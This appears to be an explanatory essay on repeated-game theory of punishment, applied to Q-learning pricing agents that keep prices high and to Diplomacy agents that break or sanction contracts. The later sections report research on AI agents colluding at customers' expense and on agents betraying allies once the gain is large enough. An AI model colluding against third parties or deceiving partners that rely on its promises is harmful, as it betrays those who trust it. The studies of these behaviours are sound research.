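When punishing an offender lowers an agent's own payoff, one way to make the agent do it is to threaten it with punishment if it refuses, and to threaten whoever must carry out that punishment in the same way. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) show in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* how this can fail. In their example, the punisher loses 2 per round while holding an offender to 0, so the threat against a reluctant punisher has to be harsher than the original one, and the next threat harsher still. Making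 each punishment longer eventually stops working, because agents that discount the future give little weight to distant losses.

In the two-player solution, both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to normal play. The punishment restarts if either player departs from it. With three or more players, the others punish the offender and afterwards receive slightly higher payoffs than they otherwise would. This can fail when all players always receive the same payoff, because rewarding the punishers also rewards the offender.

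Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that a simple penal code can sustain any course of play that some subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce. Such a code consists of one path for normal play and one punishment path for each player. If a player departs from the current path, however small the departure, that player's punishment path starts, or restarts if it was already under way.

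In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the punishment for attacking could be to keep the peace for one round while the partner attacks, after which both return to peace. An agent that refuses the punishment and attacks gets 1 instead of 0 in that round, but it must take the punishment in the next round, where it gets 0 instead of 3. Accepting the punishment immediately is worthwhile if 3γ is at least 1, so the threshold for γ is again 1/3. The partner is willing to carry out the punishment because it gets 4 for doing so.

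The table compares what happens after A attacks once and both agents then follow their policy. Under win-stay, lose-shift, described earlier, the punishment is a single round in which both agents attack.

| Policy | A's payoffs | B's payoffs | γ needed to deter an attack | Is punishing worthwhile at that γ or above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 4, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 1/3 | Yes |
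| **Tit-for-tat** | 4, 0, 4, 0, … | 0, 4, 0, 4, … | 1/3 | Only at exactly 1/3 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 4, 1, 3, 3, … | 0, 1, 3, 3, … | 1/2 | Yes |
| **One round of penance** | 4, 0, 3, 3, … | 0, 4, 3, 3, … | 1/3 | Yes |

The penance deters attacks as well as grim trigger does, and peace returns after one round. But someone who saw only that round would see B attack a peaceful partner.

Abreu's result applies when players move simultaneously within each round. *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2004) shows that it can fail when some players move after seeing what others did. In one example, the first player can cooperate or offer the other two a bribe of 10, divided between them in any way. Cooperation requires both to refuse every possible bribe. If the consequences of refusing were the same whatever the offer, each of the two would have to expect 10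 later, since each might be offered the full 10 now, but there is only 10 to share between them. The players can solve this by making what follows depend on the bribe, so that each later receives the amount it refused.

### When everyone knows the last round

Suppose two agents know that their prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten rounds. Both attack in the tenth, because no later round is left in which to retaliate. Since nothing they do in the ninth round can change this, they attack in the ninth too. The same argument applies to each earlier round, so constant attack is the only equilibrium outcome for any known number of rounds.

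In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) applied similar reasoning to a chain store that faces a new competitor in each of its markets. In the last market, there are no later entrants to scare off, so the store does better by tolerating the entrant than by fighting. Fighting earlier can't change that, so the same reasoning applies to the market before it, and so on back to the first. The store should therefore tolerate every entrant, even though fighting the first few might seem a good way to scare off the rest. Selten called the result a paradox because he did not expect well-informed people to behave this way.

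A small doubt about the other agent can restore cooperation. Suppose each agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its partner is a fixed type that always follows grim trigger, even when this is against its interests. Fudenberg and Maskin's argument can be applied to the payoffs used here, with no discounting. If n rounds remain and nobody has attacked, an agent that attacks now gets at most 4 + (n − 1), assuming that an attack leads to fighting for the rest of the game. If it follows grim trigger instead, it gets 3n from the fixed type and at least n − 1 from an ordinary partner. Keeping the peace is better if

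0.01 × 3n + 0.99 × (n − 1) > n + 3,

which holds when at least 200 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the agents can therefore keep the peace for about the first 800, even if neither is the fixed type. The possibility that an agent has a trait affects how both play, although neither has it.

The unravelling argument also depends on the one-round game having only one equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin note that if it has several, threats can work even over a known number of rounds, because players can choose the final equilibrium based on what happened earlier. Telling agents when a game will end can therefore change which outcomes are equilibria, including in experiments on language models.

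### Fights that nobody started

If agents see every move and never make mistakes, they never have to carry out a threat that works. But when their information is unreliable, they may have to fight even though nobody has broken the agreement.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees only the market price, not its rivals' output, and the price can fall either because a rival overproduces or because demand is weak. When the price falls below a set level, all firms increase output to the one-round equilibrium level for a fixed period, then restrict it again.

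The trigger level and the length of the price war are set so that no firm gains by overproducing. Extra output would bring in more profit now but make a price war more likely. In equilibrium, every firm therefore keeps to the agreement, and every price war results from weak demand. The firms fight even though they know this, because if they ignored low prices whenever they believed that everyone had cooperated, overproducing would no longer carry a risk and each firm would start doing it. A firm that cut its output alone during a price war would also lose money.

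The prisoner's dilemma can illustrate the same logic. Suppose two agents can't see each other's moves and respond only to a shared alarm. It goes off after half of all attacks and, by mistake, after 2% of peaceful rounds. Each alarm during peace starts a punishment in which both agents attack before returning to peace.

An attack gains the attacker 1 point and raises the chance of an alarm from 2% to 50%. With γ = 0.9, a one-round punishment would take about 0.85 points from the attacker on average, which is too little to deter the attack. A two-round punishment would take about 1.59 points, which is enough.

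Neither agent then has a reason to attack during peace, but the first mistaken punishment comes after 1/0.02 = 50 rounds on average. The chance of getting through 100 rounds without one is about 13%. Over a long game, the agents spend about 4% of rounds fighting and average 2.92 points per round, instead of the 3 from unbroken peace. With grim trigger, the first mistaken punishment would end the peace permanently.

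Attacking is each agent's best response during the two rounds of fighting, so a regret test would not support calling the agents vindictive. An observer who saw only those rounds might still call them that, since they would be attacking each other although neither had attacked first. If both agents stopped responding to alarms, their scores would rise at first, but each could then gain a point per round by attacking.

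Economists had misread price wars in a similar way. In Green and Porter's model, a sharp drop in prices followed by a recovery is a sign that a cartel is working. They explain that economists had usually taken this pattern to mean that established firms were trying to drive out a newcomer, or that a cartel had collapsed and re-formed. Their example is an industry with a 2.5% chance per week of a price war that lasts ten weeks, which produces about one war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, an industry they believe fits the model quite well.

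More lenient punishments don't necessarily lead to less harm. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), a blog post, quotes the economist Pearce's explanation of later work on the Green-Porter model. According to Pearce, punishing a wider range of signals less severely generally lowers the firms' profits, because the wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. In the best arrangement, play switches between the best equilibrium and the worst.

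The shared signal matters because it lets the agents start and stop fighting together. If B alone mistakes a peaceful move by A for an attack and retaliates, A sees an unprovoked attack. Two tit-for-tat agents would then take turns attacking until another mistake changed the pattern.

### Too many equilibria

The folk theorem, a group of results about repeated games, shows that threats can support many outcomes besides peace. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because an agent can always get at least 1 by attacking. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in two-player games, any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than their minimax payoffs can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough. With more players, the result requires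 further conditions on the payoffs.

Two patient agents could therefore keep the peace forever. They could also follow a schedule in which they keep the peace in 60% of rounds and both attack in the rest, for an average payoff of 2.2 each. Any departure from the schedule would lead to constant attack, which gives them 1 each.

An equilibrium can also be very unequal. Suppose B always keeps the peace and A attacks in every second round, so A averages about 3.5 and B about 1.5. If either departs from this pattern, both attack from then on. B gets 0 whenever A attacks, but if it retaliated, it would get only 1 in every later round. This arrangement is an equilibrium if γ is above about 0.77. If the agents are patient enough, A could attack in almost two-thirds of rounds and B would still do no better by fighting back. An observer would probably call A a bully and B a pacifist, even if the two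 agents would behave identically with their roles reversed.

Benoît and Krishna (1996) describe the set of equilibrium outcomes under such theorems as typically "essentially unrestricted". Explaining a fight by showing that it is an equilibrium therefore predicts very little when agents are patient, because constant peace, occasional fighting, exploitation and constant war could all be equilibria too. The explanation is more informative when agents are impatient. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, constant attack is the only equilibrium if γ is below 1/2.

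Adding a small chance that the other agent follows a fixed strategy doesn't settle which outcome to predict. Fudenberg and Maskin show that different choices of that strategy can support the whole range of outcomes, even if the chance is tiny. A theorist would still have to justify the choice.

Predicting which outcome will occur requires a rule for selecting an equilibrium. One option is to assume that agents choose the equilibrium with the highest equal payoffs. Another is to use a model of learning to work out which equilibrium they are likely to reach. The first rule would predict peace in the prisoner's dilemma whenever γ is at least 1/3, but Q-learners with the same payoffs may spend most of their time fighting.

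A claim about particular policies is also easier to test than a claim that some equilibrium explains the fight. If agents use grim trigger, one forced attack should end the peace permanently. If firms behave as in Green and Porter's model, price wars should follow low prices and should disappear once firms can observe each other's output. But a response can look like punishment without deterring deviation. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) studied simulated pricing agents that cut prices after a rival did, and found that the best available deviation still raised profits by 17.5% on average.

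## Do learning agents really learn to punish?

The best-known evidence that learning agents punish one another comes from a simulated market. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two sellers set prices simultaneously each round. Both used Q-learning, and each could see only the two prices from the previous round. They could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market.

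Each unit cost a seller 1 to supply. In a single round, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, but the two sellers would earn the most together at about 1.92. Undercutting counts as aggression here because it lowers the other seller's profit. Keeping the price high is peaceful between the sellers, though their customers pay more. Each seller could choose among 15 prices, so its table had 225 rows, one for every pair of previous prices.

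The sellers learned to charge well above 1.47. Their profits rose about 85% of the way from the one-round equilibrium to what a perfect cartel would earn. To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut the other for one round after learning had finished. The other seller cut its price too, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The price war nearly always cost the first seller more than it had gained from the cut.

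The researchers read this as reward and punishment. They define collusion as high prices sustained by such a scheme, not high prices that persist because the sellers have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. In about half of the sessions, the two policies were a Nash equilibrium on path, and the average loss from not playing a best response on path was only 0.2%. The policies were rarely best responses in every situation, so few pairs met Selten's stricter standard. When the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, as the theory of retaliation predicts for less patient sellers.

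### Price wars without punishment

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises set off price wars too, although sellers defending high prices would have no obvious reason to fight a rival that raised its price. Algorithms could also settle on outcomes worse for them than the one-round equilibrium and penalise departures from those. Epivent and Lambin accept that this can happen in equilibrium, and under Abreu's penal codes any departure from the expected path can trigger punishment, but human cartels don't usually behave this way.

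A price war may not be a response to the rival. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, showed that algorithms can learn reward and punishment schemes that don't depend on the rival's actions, which he calls self-punishment. After a seller cuts its price, its own policy leads it through a period of low profits. This can make a forced cut look costly, but it can't deter a seller that is free to change its whole policy. If the rival's prices don't depend on what the seller does, the seller's best response is to charge the most profitable price in each round.

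A forced cut can also be unprofitable when the policies are not an equilibrium, as den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel showed in *Artificial Collusion* (2022). They allowed only two prices, the one-round equilibrium price (low) and the cartel price (high). The market then becomes a prisoner's dilemma with R = 0.3375, S = 0.1180, T = 0.3679 and P = 0.2229. Suppose the sellers follow these policies:

| Prices in the last round | Seller 1's next price | Seller 2's next price |
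|---|---|---|
| **Both high** | High | High |
| **Only seller 1 low** | Low | Low |
| **Only seller 2 low** | High | High |
| **Both low** | High | High |

Both sellers start with the high price. If a researcher forces seller 1 to charge the low price once, both sellers charge it in the next round and then return to the high price. Seller 1 gains 0.0304 from the cut and loses 0.1146 in the next round, so the cut is unprofitable if the discount factor is above about 0.27. Calvano and colleagues observed this pattern.

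But seller 1 never responds when seller 2 undercuts it. Seller 2 could charge the low price in every round and earn about 9% more, so the policies are not an equilibrium. In this example, a researcher could discover the problem by forcing seller 2 to cut its price. With 15 prices and 225 situations, however, a seller can depart from its policy in far more ways than a researcher can try one by one.

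In simulations with the same two prices, some sellers did learn to punish. Den Boer and colleagues found that 41% of 1,000 runs ended with both sellers using win-stay, lose-shift, which punishes a price cut with one round of low prices. Runs began to settle on this policy only after the exploration rate fell below 29%, the point at which it becomes an equilibrium. This timing supports an equilibrium explanation for those runs. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also reports that the most successful Q-learners in a simple market used win-stay, lose-shift.

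In about 53% of den Boer and colleagues' runs, the sellers' final policies were not an equilibrium, but many of these sellers still kept prices high. Across all runs, both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, while only 43% of runs ended in an equilibrium that includes punishment.

High prices may not require threats. As described earlier, learners without memory can return to peace together, because both find mutual attack unrewarding at about the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling", and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe it as a correlation between errors in the two agents' estimates. Conjeaud says that Banchio and Mantegazza proved that the agents stop cooperating if they update their estimates for every action after each round, including the actions they did not take. Each agent would then learn that it could have earned more by attacking.

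Coupling may explain only part of the original result, because Calvano and colleagues found that sellers without memory made only modest extra profits in their market. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues respond to related criticism from other economists and maintain that algorithms that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

The sellers may also have adapted to one particular partner. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn switched learning off and paired sellers from training runs that differed only in their random seed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that prices then fell, on average, to the one-round equilibrium. Eschenbaum and colleagues attributed this to overfitting to the training partner, which Lanctot and colleagues had also seen in laser tag. Prices stayed high after the change of partner when each seller could see only its own last price,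 presumably because a policy that doesn't use the rival's price can't depend on which rival it faces.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso applied several of these tests to the same sellers. They trained 1,024 pairs in the original market, then froze the policies to stop further learning and exploration. They measured prices with a collusion index that is 0 at the one-round equilibrium price and 1 at the cartel price. The index averaged 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78.

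They first repeated the original experiment and got the same result. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs both prices returned to their earlier pattern, after 4.7 rounds on average. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average, it raised profit by 0.035 in the first round and lowered discounted profit by 0.208 afterwards.

The researchers then used dynamic programming to calculate each seller's best response to its frozen partner. The best response earned 17.5% more on average than the seller's own policy. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

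Almost every seller could gain by changing its policy, even though a price cut loses money in 92% of pairs in the one-round test. In that test, researchers force a single move and then let the seller's learned policy take over again. Exploration had faded by the time prices settled, so the seller had little practice with the situations that follow a cut and may handle them badly. Some of the loss attributed to the cut may therefore come from the seller's own later mistakes, which a best response would also correct.

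The same point may explain why Calvano and colleagues found such small losses. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the original method as also changing one move at a time, and only in on-path situations. A seller may gain nothing from any single change of this kind but still profit from a plan that takes several unusual moves.

The best-response calculation shows that these pairs were not in equilibrium. The price war deterred a simple one-round cut, but not the cuts a seller would make if it knew how its partner would respond. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because the sellers never tried the cuts that would have been profitable.

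The return to high prices is weaker evidence of punishment than it might seem. Once the policies are frozen, the prices in one round determine the prices in the next. Since there are only 225 possible pairs of prices, the prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers, every starting point led to the same final prices or the same cycle of prices, so those sellers would return there after any disturbance. A forced price rise also led the rival to cut its price in 960 pairs of sellers.

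For comparison, the researchers filled sellers' tables with random numbers. These untrained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, and took 14 rounds on average instead of 5. Training therefore made the return faster and more reliable, but pairs would often have returned without it.

Calvano and colleagues had given a reason to doubt that the return was merely mechanical. After a small forced price cut, both sellers cut their prices further before raising them, which makes sense as punishment but seems odd if the system is simply returning to its earlier state. Two fixed policies can also produce these extra cuts, though, if their rows for nearby prices happen to specify low prices, so the cuts are at most suggestive of punishment.

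Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each seller with a scripted opponent that used grim trigger and started at a cooperative price. Within four rounds, 77% of sellers had undercut it and set off permanent punishment. The sellers had never faced this opponent and couldn't learn during the test, so with more experience they might have learned not to undercut it. But the result shows that they didn't already have a general policy for cooperating with an opponent that punishes.

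A table that covers only the last round can express punishment. The researchers wrote two punishing policies by hand in the same 225-row format, and both worked as intended. One charged the one-round equilibrium price for as long as its rival undercut it and then raised its price again, while the other kept charging the equilibrium price permanently. The sellers could therefore have learned to punish in this way, but they didn't.

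In the last test, the researchers paired sellers from different runs at random, and the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when the new partners came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so differences in price level alone don't explain the drop. If each seller had learned its own policy for keeping prices high, that policy should have worked with at least some of the new partners.

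### Limits of the audit

All these sellers learned with tables, in one simulated market and with one discount factor. Most of them trained for a fixed two million rounds, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained theirs until the policies stopped changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under that original stopping rule, the average gain from a best response fell from 17.5% to 10.4%. The one-round cut was still unprofitable in all five pairs, and four of the five sellers tested against grim trigger still undercut it. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop suggests that unfinished training accounted for part of the original gain.

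The number of available prices also affects collusion. With the same amount of training, the collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200. The researchers had predicted a decline, because a larger table gives sellers less experience of each situation. The outcome therefore depends on an experimenter's choice that has little to do with the sellers' incentives.

Tests that freeze the agents' policies also can't detect one possible kind of retaliation, because it depends on continued learning. If a rival keeps undercutting a Q-learner that is still learning, the learner's estimate of the high price's value falls until it stops charging that price. Conjeaud calls this a form of reactive commitment to cooperation, and it works even for learners that can't see the rival's price. It might make prolonged undercutting unprofitable.

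### Removing the retaliation

In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) assume that learning agents punish, rather than testing whether they do. They treat the learned policies as an implicit version of Abreu's penal codes, and call this an "empirically motivated modeling assumption" based on the original price wars. They then try to lower prices by discouraging retaliation.

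Their method measures how much a seller's behaviour depends on whether its rival has just defected. Let p(a) be the probability that the seller charges price a after a defection, and q(a) the probability that it does so after cooperation. The total variation distance between the two is

½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where the sum covers every price. The distance is 0 if the seller behaves the same way in both cases, and 1 if it never charges the same price in both. With two prices, a seller that charges the low one 90% of the time after a defection and 10% of the time otherwise has a distance of 0.8.

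Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, under their assumptions, any penal code that uses punishment to sustain a non-equilibrium path requires a distance above some minimum. But a large distance doesn't imply a penal code. The sellers in the audit changed their prices after a cut, so their distance would have been positive whether or not that response made undercutting unprofitable.

The researchers subtracted a penalty proportional to this distance from each seller's reward. They also regularly updated the seller's estimates with invented experiences in which it undercut its rival and suffered no retaliation. Together, these changes lowered an index of excess profit from 0.88 to about 0.003. The penalty alone lowered the index only partly, and the invented experiences alone barely changed it.

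If only the threat of retaliation had kept prices high, the penalty might have been enough to lower them. Sivachandran and Paleja worried that two sellers could keep prices high without threats, by settling on the cartel price without reacting to each other. But if prices stayed high only because sellers never discovered that undercutting is profitable, the invented experiences should have lowered prices on their own, and they hardly did. Real price wars during training may have outweighed the invented ones. The combined method may be a useful remedy, but its success doesn't establish that the original policies were penal codes.

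### A convention between two agents

Most of the audited sellers had learned a pair-specific convention, a pattern of play that exists only between agents trained together. Neither of the usual explanations fits these sellers well. Their policies were not best responses to each other, so an equilibrium did not enforce the high prices. They also had no stable tendency to cooperate and retaliate, since a new partner was enough to disrupt it.

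Suppose A and B both normally charge 1.78, and B drops to 1.55 for one round. A's table may then specify 1.51 and B's 1.58. Each seller next looks up the row for those two prices, and so on until both are back at 1.78. This sequence depends on both tables. If C replaces B, it may answer 1.51 with a price that B never charged in that situation. A then has to use a row that it rarely visited in training, which may not lead back to 1.78. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that such a pair may be in a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each seller's untested beliefs about its partner can be wrong.

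Some learned policies can work with a new partner. Win-stay, lose-shift is the same four-row policy in every run, so two sellers that learned it separately could return to high prices within two rounds of a cut. About 43% of sellers in den Boer and colleagues' simulations ended with it. If they changed partners at random, both sellers would have it in about 18% of the new pairs, compared with 41% of the original ones. Sellers in small markets may therefore learn to punish in a way that allows cooperation with some new partners, while those in larger markets learn conventions that fail with almost any new partner.

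Sellers that continue to learn can form a new convention with a new partner. When Calvano and colleagues swapped partners and left learning on, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered much of the loss over tens of thousands of rounds, less than a tenth of the original training time. A regulator that separated the sellers might therefore lower prices only for a while. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* found that outcomes differed greatly in markets that mixed people with algorithms, because people's strategies varied so much.

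### Agents that anticipate learning

The Q-learners in these markets do not account for how their own behaviour affects what their partner learns. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an algorithm from 2018, does account for this. A LOLA agent estimates how its partner's policy will change at the next learning step and uses that estimate to choose its own policy.

The prisoner's dilemma used earlier (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1) shows why this can lead to reciprocity. Suppose B keeps the peace in a random share q of rounds. A keeps the peace with probability x after a peaceful move by B and with probability y after an attack. B's average payoff is then

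1 − q + 3[y + (x − y)q].

B gains from being more peaceful if x − y is above 1/3, that is, if A responds strongly enough to what B does.

Suppose A starts with x = y, so it doesn't respond to B's actions, and q is 1/2. An ordinary learner treats q as fixed. Raising either x or y lowers its payoff at a rate of 0.5, so it learns to attack more often whatever B does. A LOLA agent also takes B's next learning step into account. If that step changes q by 0.1 times the slope of B's payoff, A's payoff rises at a rate of 0.5 as x increases and falls at a rate of 1.5 as y increases. A therefore learns to respond to peace with peace and to attacks with attacks.

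This kind of retaliation is better founded than the audited sellers' price wars because it comes from the effect that A's responses have on B. It could work with a new partner if the partner learns roughly as A expects. It would have no such effect on a partner with a frozen policy, so researchers would have to test it with learning switched on. Later algorithms of this type, called opponent shaping, look more than one learning step ahead. But an agent that can influence its partner's learning might use this to exploit the partner instead of avoiding conflict.

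The text that language models learn from could be another basis for reciprocity. Sivachandran and Paleja cite two 2024 studies as evidence that agents built on language models can behave collusively. The training text contains many accounts of cartels, price wars and tit-for-tat, so a model might retaliate against a seller it has never traded with. Such retaliation would be closer to a trait of the model than to a convention specific to one pair of agents. To establish this, a researcher would have to force a price cut and also change the partner, preferably to a different model, because two copies of the same model share their training even if they have never traded with each other. High prices alone would not be enough, nor would a price war after a forced cut with the original partner.

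## Why do trained Diplomacy agents break agreements?

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players need allies to make progress, but only one of them can win outright. The map of Europe has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one unit, an army or a fleet, for each. Gaining centres lets a player build more units, and a player who controls 18 wins. All units are equally strong, so an attack on an occupied province fails unless another unit supports it. Alliances matter because the supporting unit can belong to a different player.

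Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the standard game they negotiate before each round of moves, but their promises are not binding. A player learns that an ally has broken a promise only when the attack is already under way.

In Diplomacy, captured centres give the attacker more units and leave the victim with fewer, so a successful attack weakens the player most likely to retaliate. This differs from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the victim of a defection can retaliate as strongly as before.

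### When an ally becomes worth attacking

Suppose each further turn of an alliance with B raises A's chance of winning by 1 percentage point. A surprise attack on B would raise it by 6 points immediately but end the alliance. A then does better to attack if fewer than six turns of the alliance remain. If B would retaliate and lower A's chance by 2 points per turn, A does better to attack only if fewer than two turns remain. If the attack would leave B too weak to retaliate, the threshold is six turns again.

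The value of an alliance also depends on how players score a game that nobody wins. The rulebook from Wizards of the Coast lets the surviving players agree to share equally in a draw. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe another common system, sum-of-squares scoring, which gives a player with C centres a share of

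C² / (the sum of every player's centres squared).

Suppose A and B can eliminate the last other player and agree to a draw with 17 centres each. If A attacks B now instead, it has a 35% chance of winning and a 35% chance of losing to someone else. The remaining 30% is a draw in which A has 16 centres and the other two players have 10 and 8. With a win worth 1, A's expected scores are:

| Scoring rule | Keep the alliance | Attack |
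|---|---|---|
| **Only a sole winner scores** | 0 | 0.35 |
| **Survivors share a draw equally** | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| **Sum of squares** | 0.50 | 0.53 |

A should keep its promise only if survivors share a draw equally. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the three-way draw is worth 0.61 to A instead of 0.33, which makes the attack worthwhile. Another option, in the Renegade Game Studios rulebook, is to end the game after a fixed number of turns and give victory to the player with the most centres. Every player can then attack an ally on the last turn without fear of retaliation.

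### Agents that make contracts

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind studied broken promises in Diplomacy in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (*Nature Communications*, December 2022). They began with existing agents that could not communicate, from *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020). Those agents had learned first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning.

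To choose a move, an agent sampled some candidate moves, simulated what the other players might do that turn, and picked the candidate with the highest estimated chance of winning the game. The chosen move was an approximate best response, based on a simulation of one turn and a neural network's estimates for everything after that.

Kramár and colleagues stopped training these networks and let pairs of agents agree on contracts for the coming turn. In one version, the only possible contract was peace, which barred each side from moving into the other's provinces or supply centres, or helping anyone else do so. In the other version, a contract specified every move both sides would make. The agents exchanged only these formal proposals, unlike Meta's Cicero, which negotiated in ordinary language.

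Baseline Negotiators always kept their contracts. When they could agree only on peace, they won up to 1.56 times as often as agents without communication, and this rose to up to 2.49 times when they could agree on exact moves.

The researchers then wrote two agents that could break contracts. A Simple Deviator agrees to contracts like a Baseline Negotiator but chooses its moves as if it had made none. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will comply. It searches for the best move that keeps its contracts, then for the best move of any kind, and breaks a contract whenever it estimates that doing so has a higher value.

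The researchers tried every mix of deviators and Baseline Negotiators, from one deviator to six, and measured win rates over 10,000 games. Simple Deviators won significantly more often than the honest agents, and Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often.

Simple Deviators did well even though they make no attempt to exploit a partner's promise. The honest partner restricts its own moves and plans as if the other side will do the same, so it may leave a centre undefended. A Simple Deviator can then take that centre without having planned a betrayal.

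### Cutting off contact and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues tested two defences against Conditional Deviators. One, the Binary Negotiator, stops making contracts for the rest of the game with any agent that has broken one with it. The deviator loses the benefits of future cooperation but suffers no other penalty. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, and in some line-ups the Binary Negotiators won more often. Deviators could still have the advantage when the game included few Binary Negotiators.

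A Sanctioning Agent goes further. After agent j breaks a contract with it, Sanctioning Agent i chooses moves that maximise

Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the two agents' estimated chances of winning and α is the weight on harming the deviator. The researchers set α to 1. Suppose one move would give the Sanctioning Agent a 22% chance of winning and leave the deviator with 30%, while another would give them 20% and 25%. The Sanctioning Agent picks the second move, giving up 2 points of its own to take 5 from the deviator. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent.

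Conditional Deviators may do badly partly because they break contracts for even a slight gain, which provokes retaliation early in the game. The researchers therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is above a set threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on, it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. To choose the thresholds, the researchers tested many combinations against six Sanctioning Agents, playing over 40,000 games for each combination.

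| Result for the best Learned Deviator | Peace contracts | Contracts on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Contracts kept** | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| **Average turn of the first break** | 82 | 93 |
| **Average length of games with a break** | 101 | 110 |
| **Games won after a break** | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| **Win rate compared with a Sanctioning Agent** | 1.7% higher | 1.0% higher |

The Learned Deviator had only a tiny overall advantage, although it won more than half of the games in which it broke an agreement, a high rate for a seven-player game. It waits until its position is favourable before breaking an agreement, so it would probably have won many of those games anyway.

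Kramár and colleagues point out that people who play Diplomacy also sometimes keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. They suggest that the game's design may explain the similarity, since it rewards betraying a partner who would struggle to respond. The agents' behavior isn't entirely independent of human play, though, because their basic policies came partly from human games.

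### What the designers built in

These experiments support an explanation based on payoffs. All the agents used the same networks to propose moves and estimate their chances of winning. When partners kept trusting an agent that looked for its best reply, that agent broke contracts and won more often. Once partners retaliated, the most successful deviator almost never broke a contract.

However, the researchers programmed both betrayal and retaliation, so the agents did not discover either through training. Even the Learned Deviator learned only two thresholds, which determine when it starts breaking contracts using a method the researchers had written. The study therefore shows when betrayal benefits an agent, but leaves open whether reinforcement learning would produce it.

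The Conditional Deviators also kept breaking contracts with Sanctioning Agents, even when this made them lose more often. Their estimates came from training without contracts, so they could not account for later sanctions. A Conditional Deviator's betrayal was the best move it could find by its own one-turn estimate, but not a best response over the whole game.

The sanctions are similarly hard to attribute to the game. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), a plain-language summary, calls a Sanctioning Agent "an opponent with a grudge". The term αVⱼ makes it favor actions that harm agents that have broken a contract with it, so the threat that keeps the Learned Deviator to its agreements is itself built in.

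An agent that can keep learning might stop sanctioning, because sanctioning lowers its own chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only near an equilibrium, and that its members may have reasons to stop sanctioning or start breaking contracts themselves. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or keeping track of reputations, could help sustain cooperation.

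### Conventions from self-play

Other researchers have trained agents for No-Press Diplomacy, a version without negotiation. Players can still signal an alliance through their moves, for example by supporting each other's units. Most of these agents learned at least partly from human games. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019), for instance, trained its agents on more than 150,000.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) instead trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, meaning games against copies of itself. On each turn, DORA samples possible moves for every player, estimates their results with a neural network, and calculates an approximate equilibrium for that turn. It uses double oracle, described earlier, to find moves it might otherwise miss.

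The researchers then placed one agent among six copies of another. An agent that is as good as the others and can work with them should average one-seventh of the total score, or 14.3%. SearchBot, one of the opponents, is an earlier agent based on human games.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| **DORA** | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| **SearchBot** | DORA | 1.1% |
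| **DORA** | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| **DORA from another run** | DORA | 3.2% |

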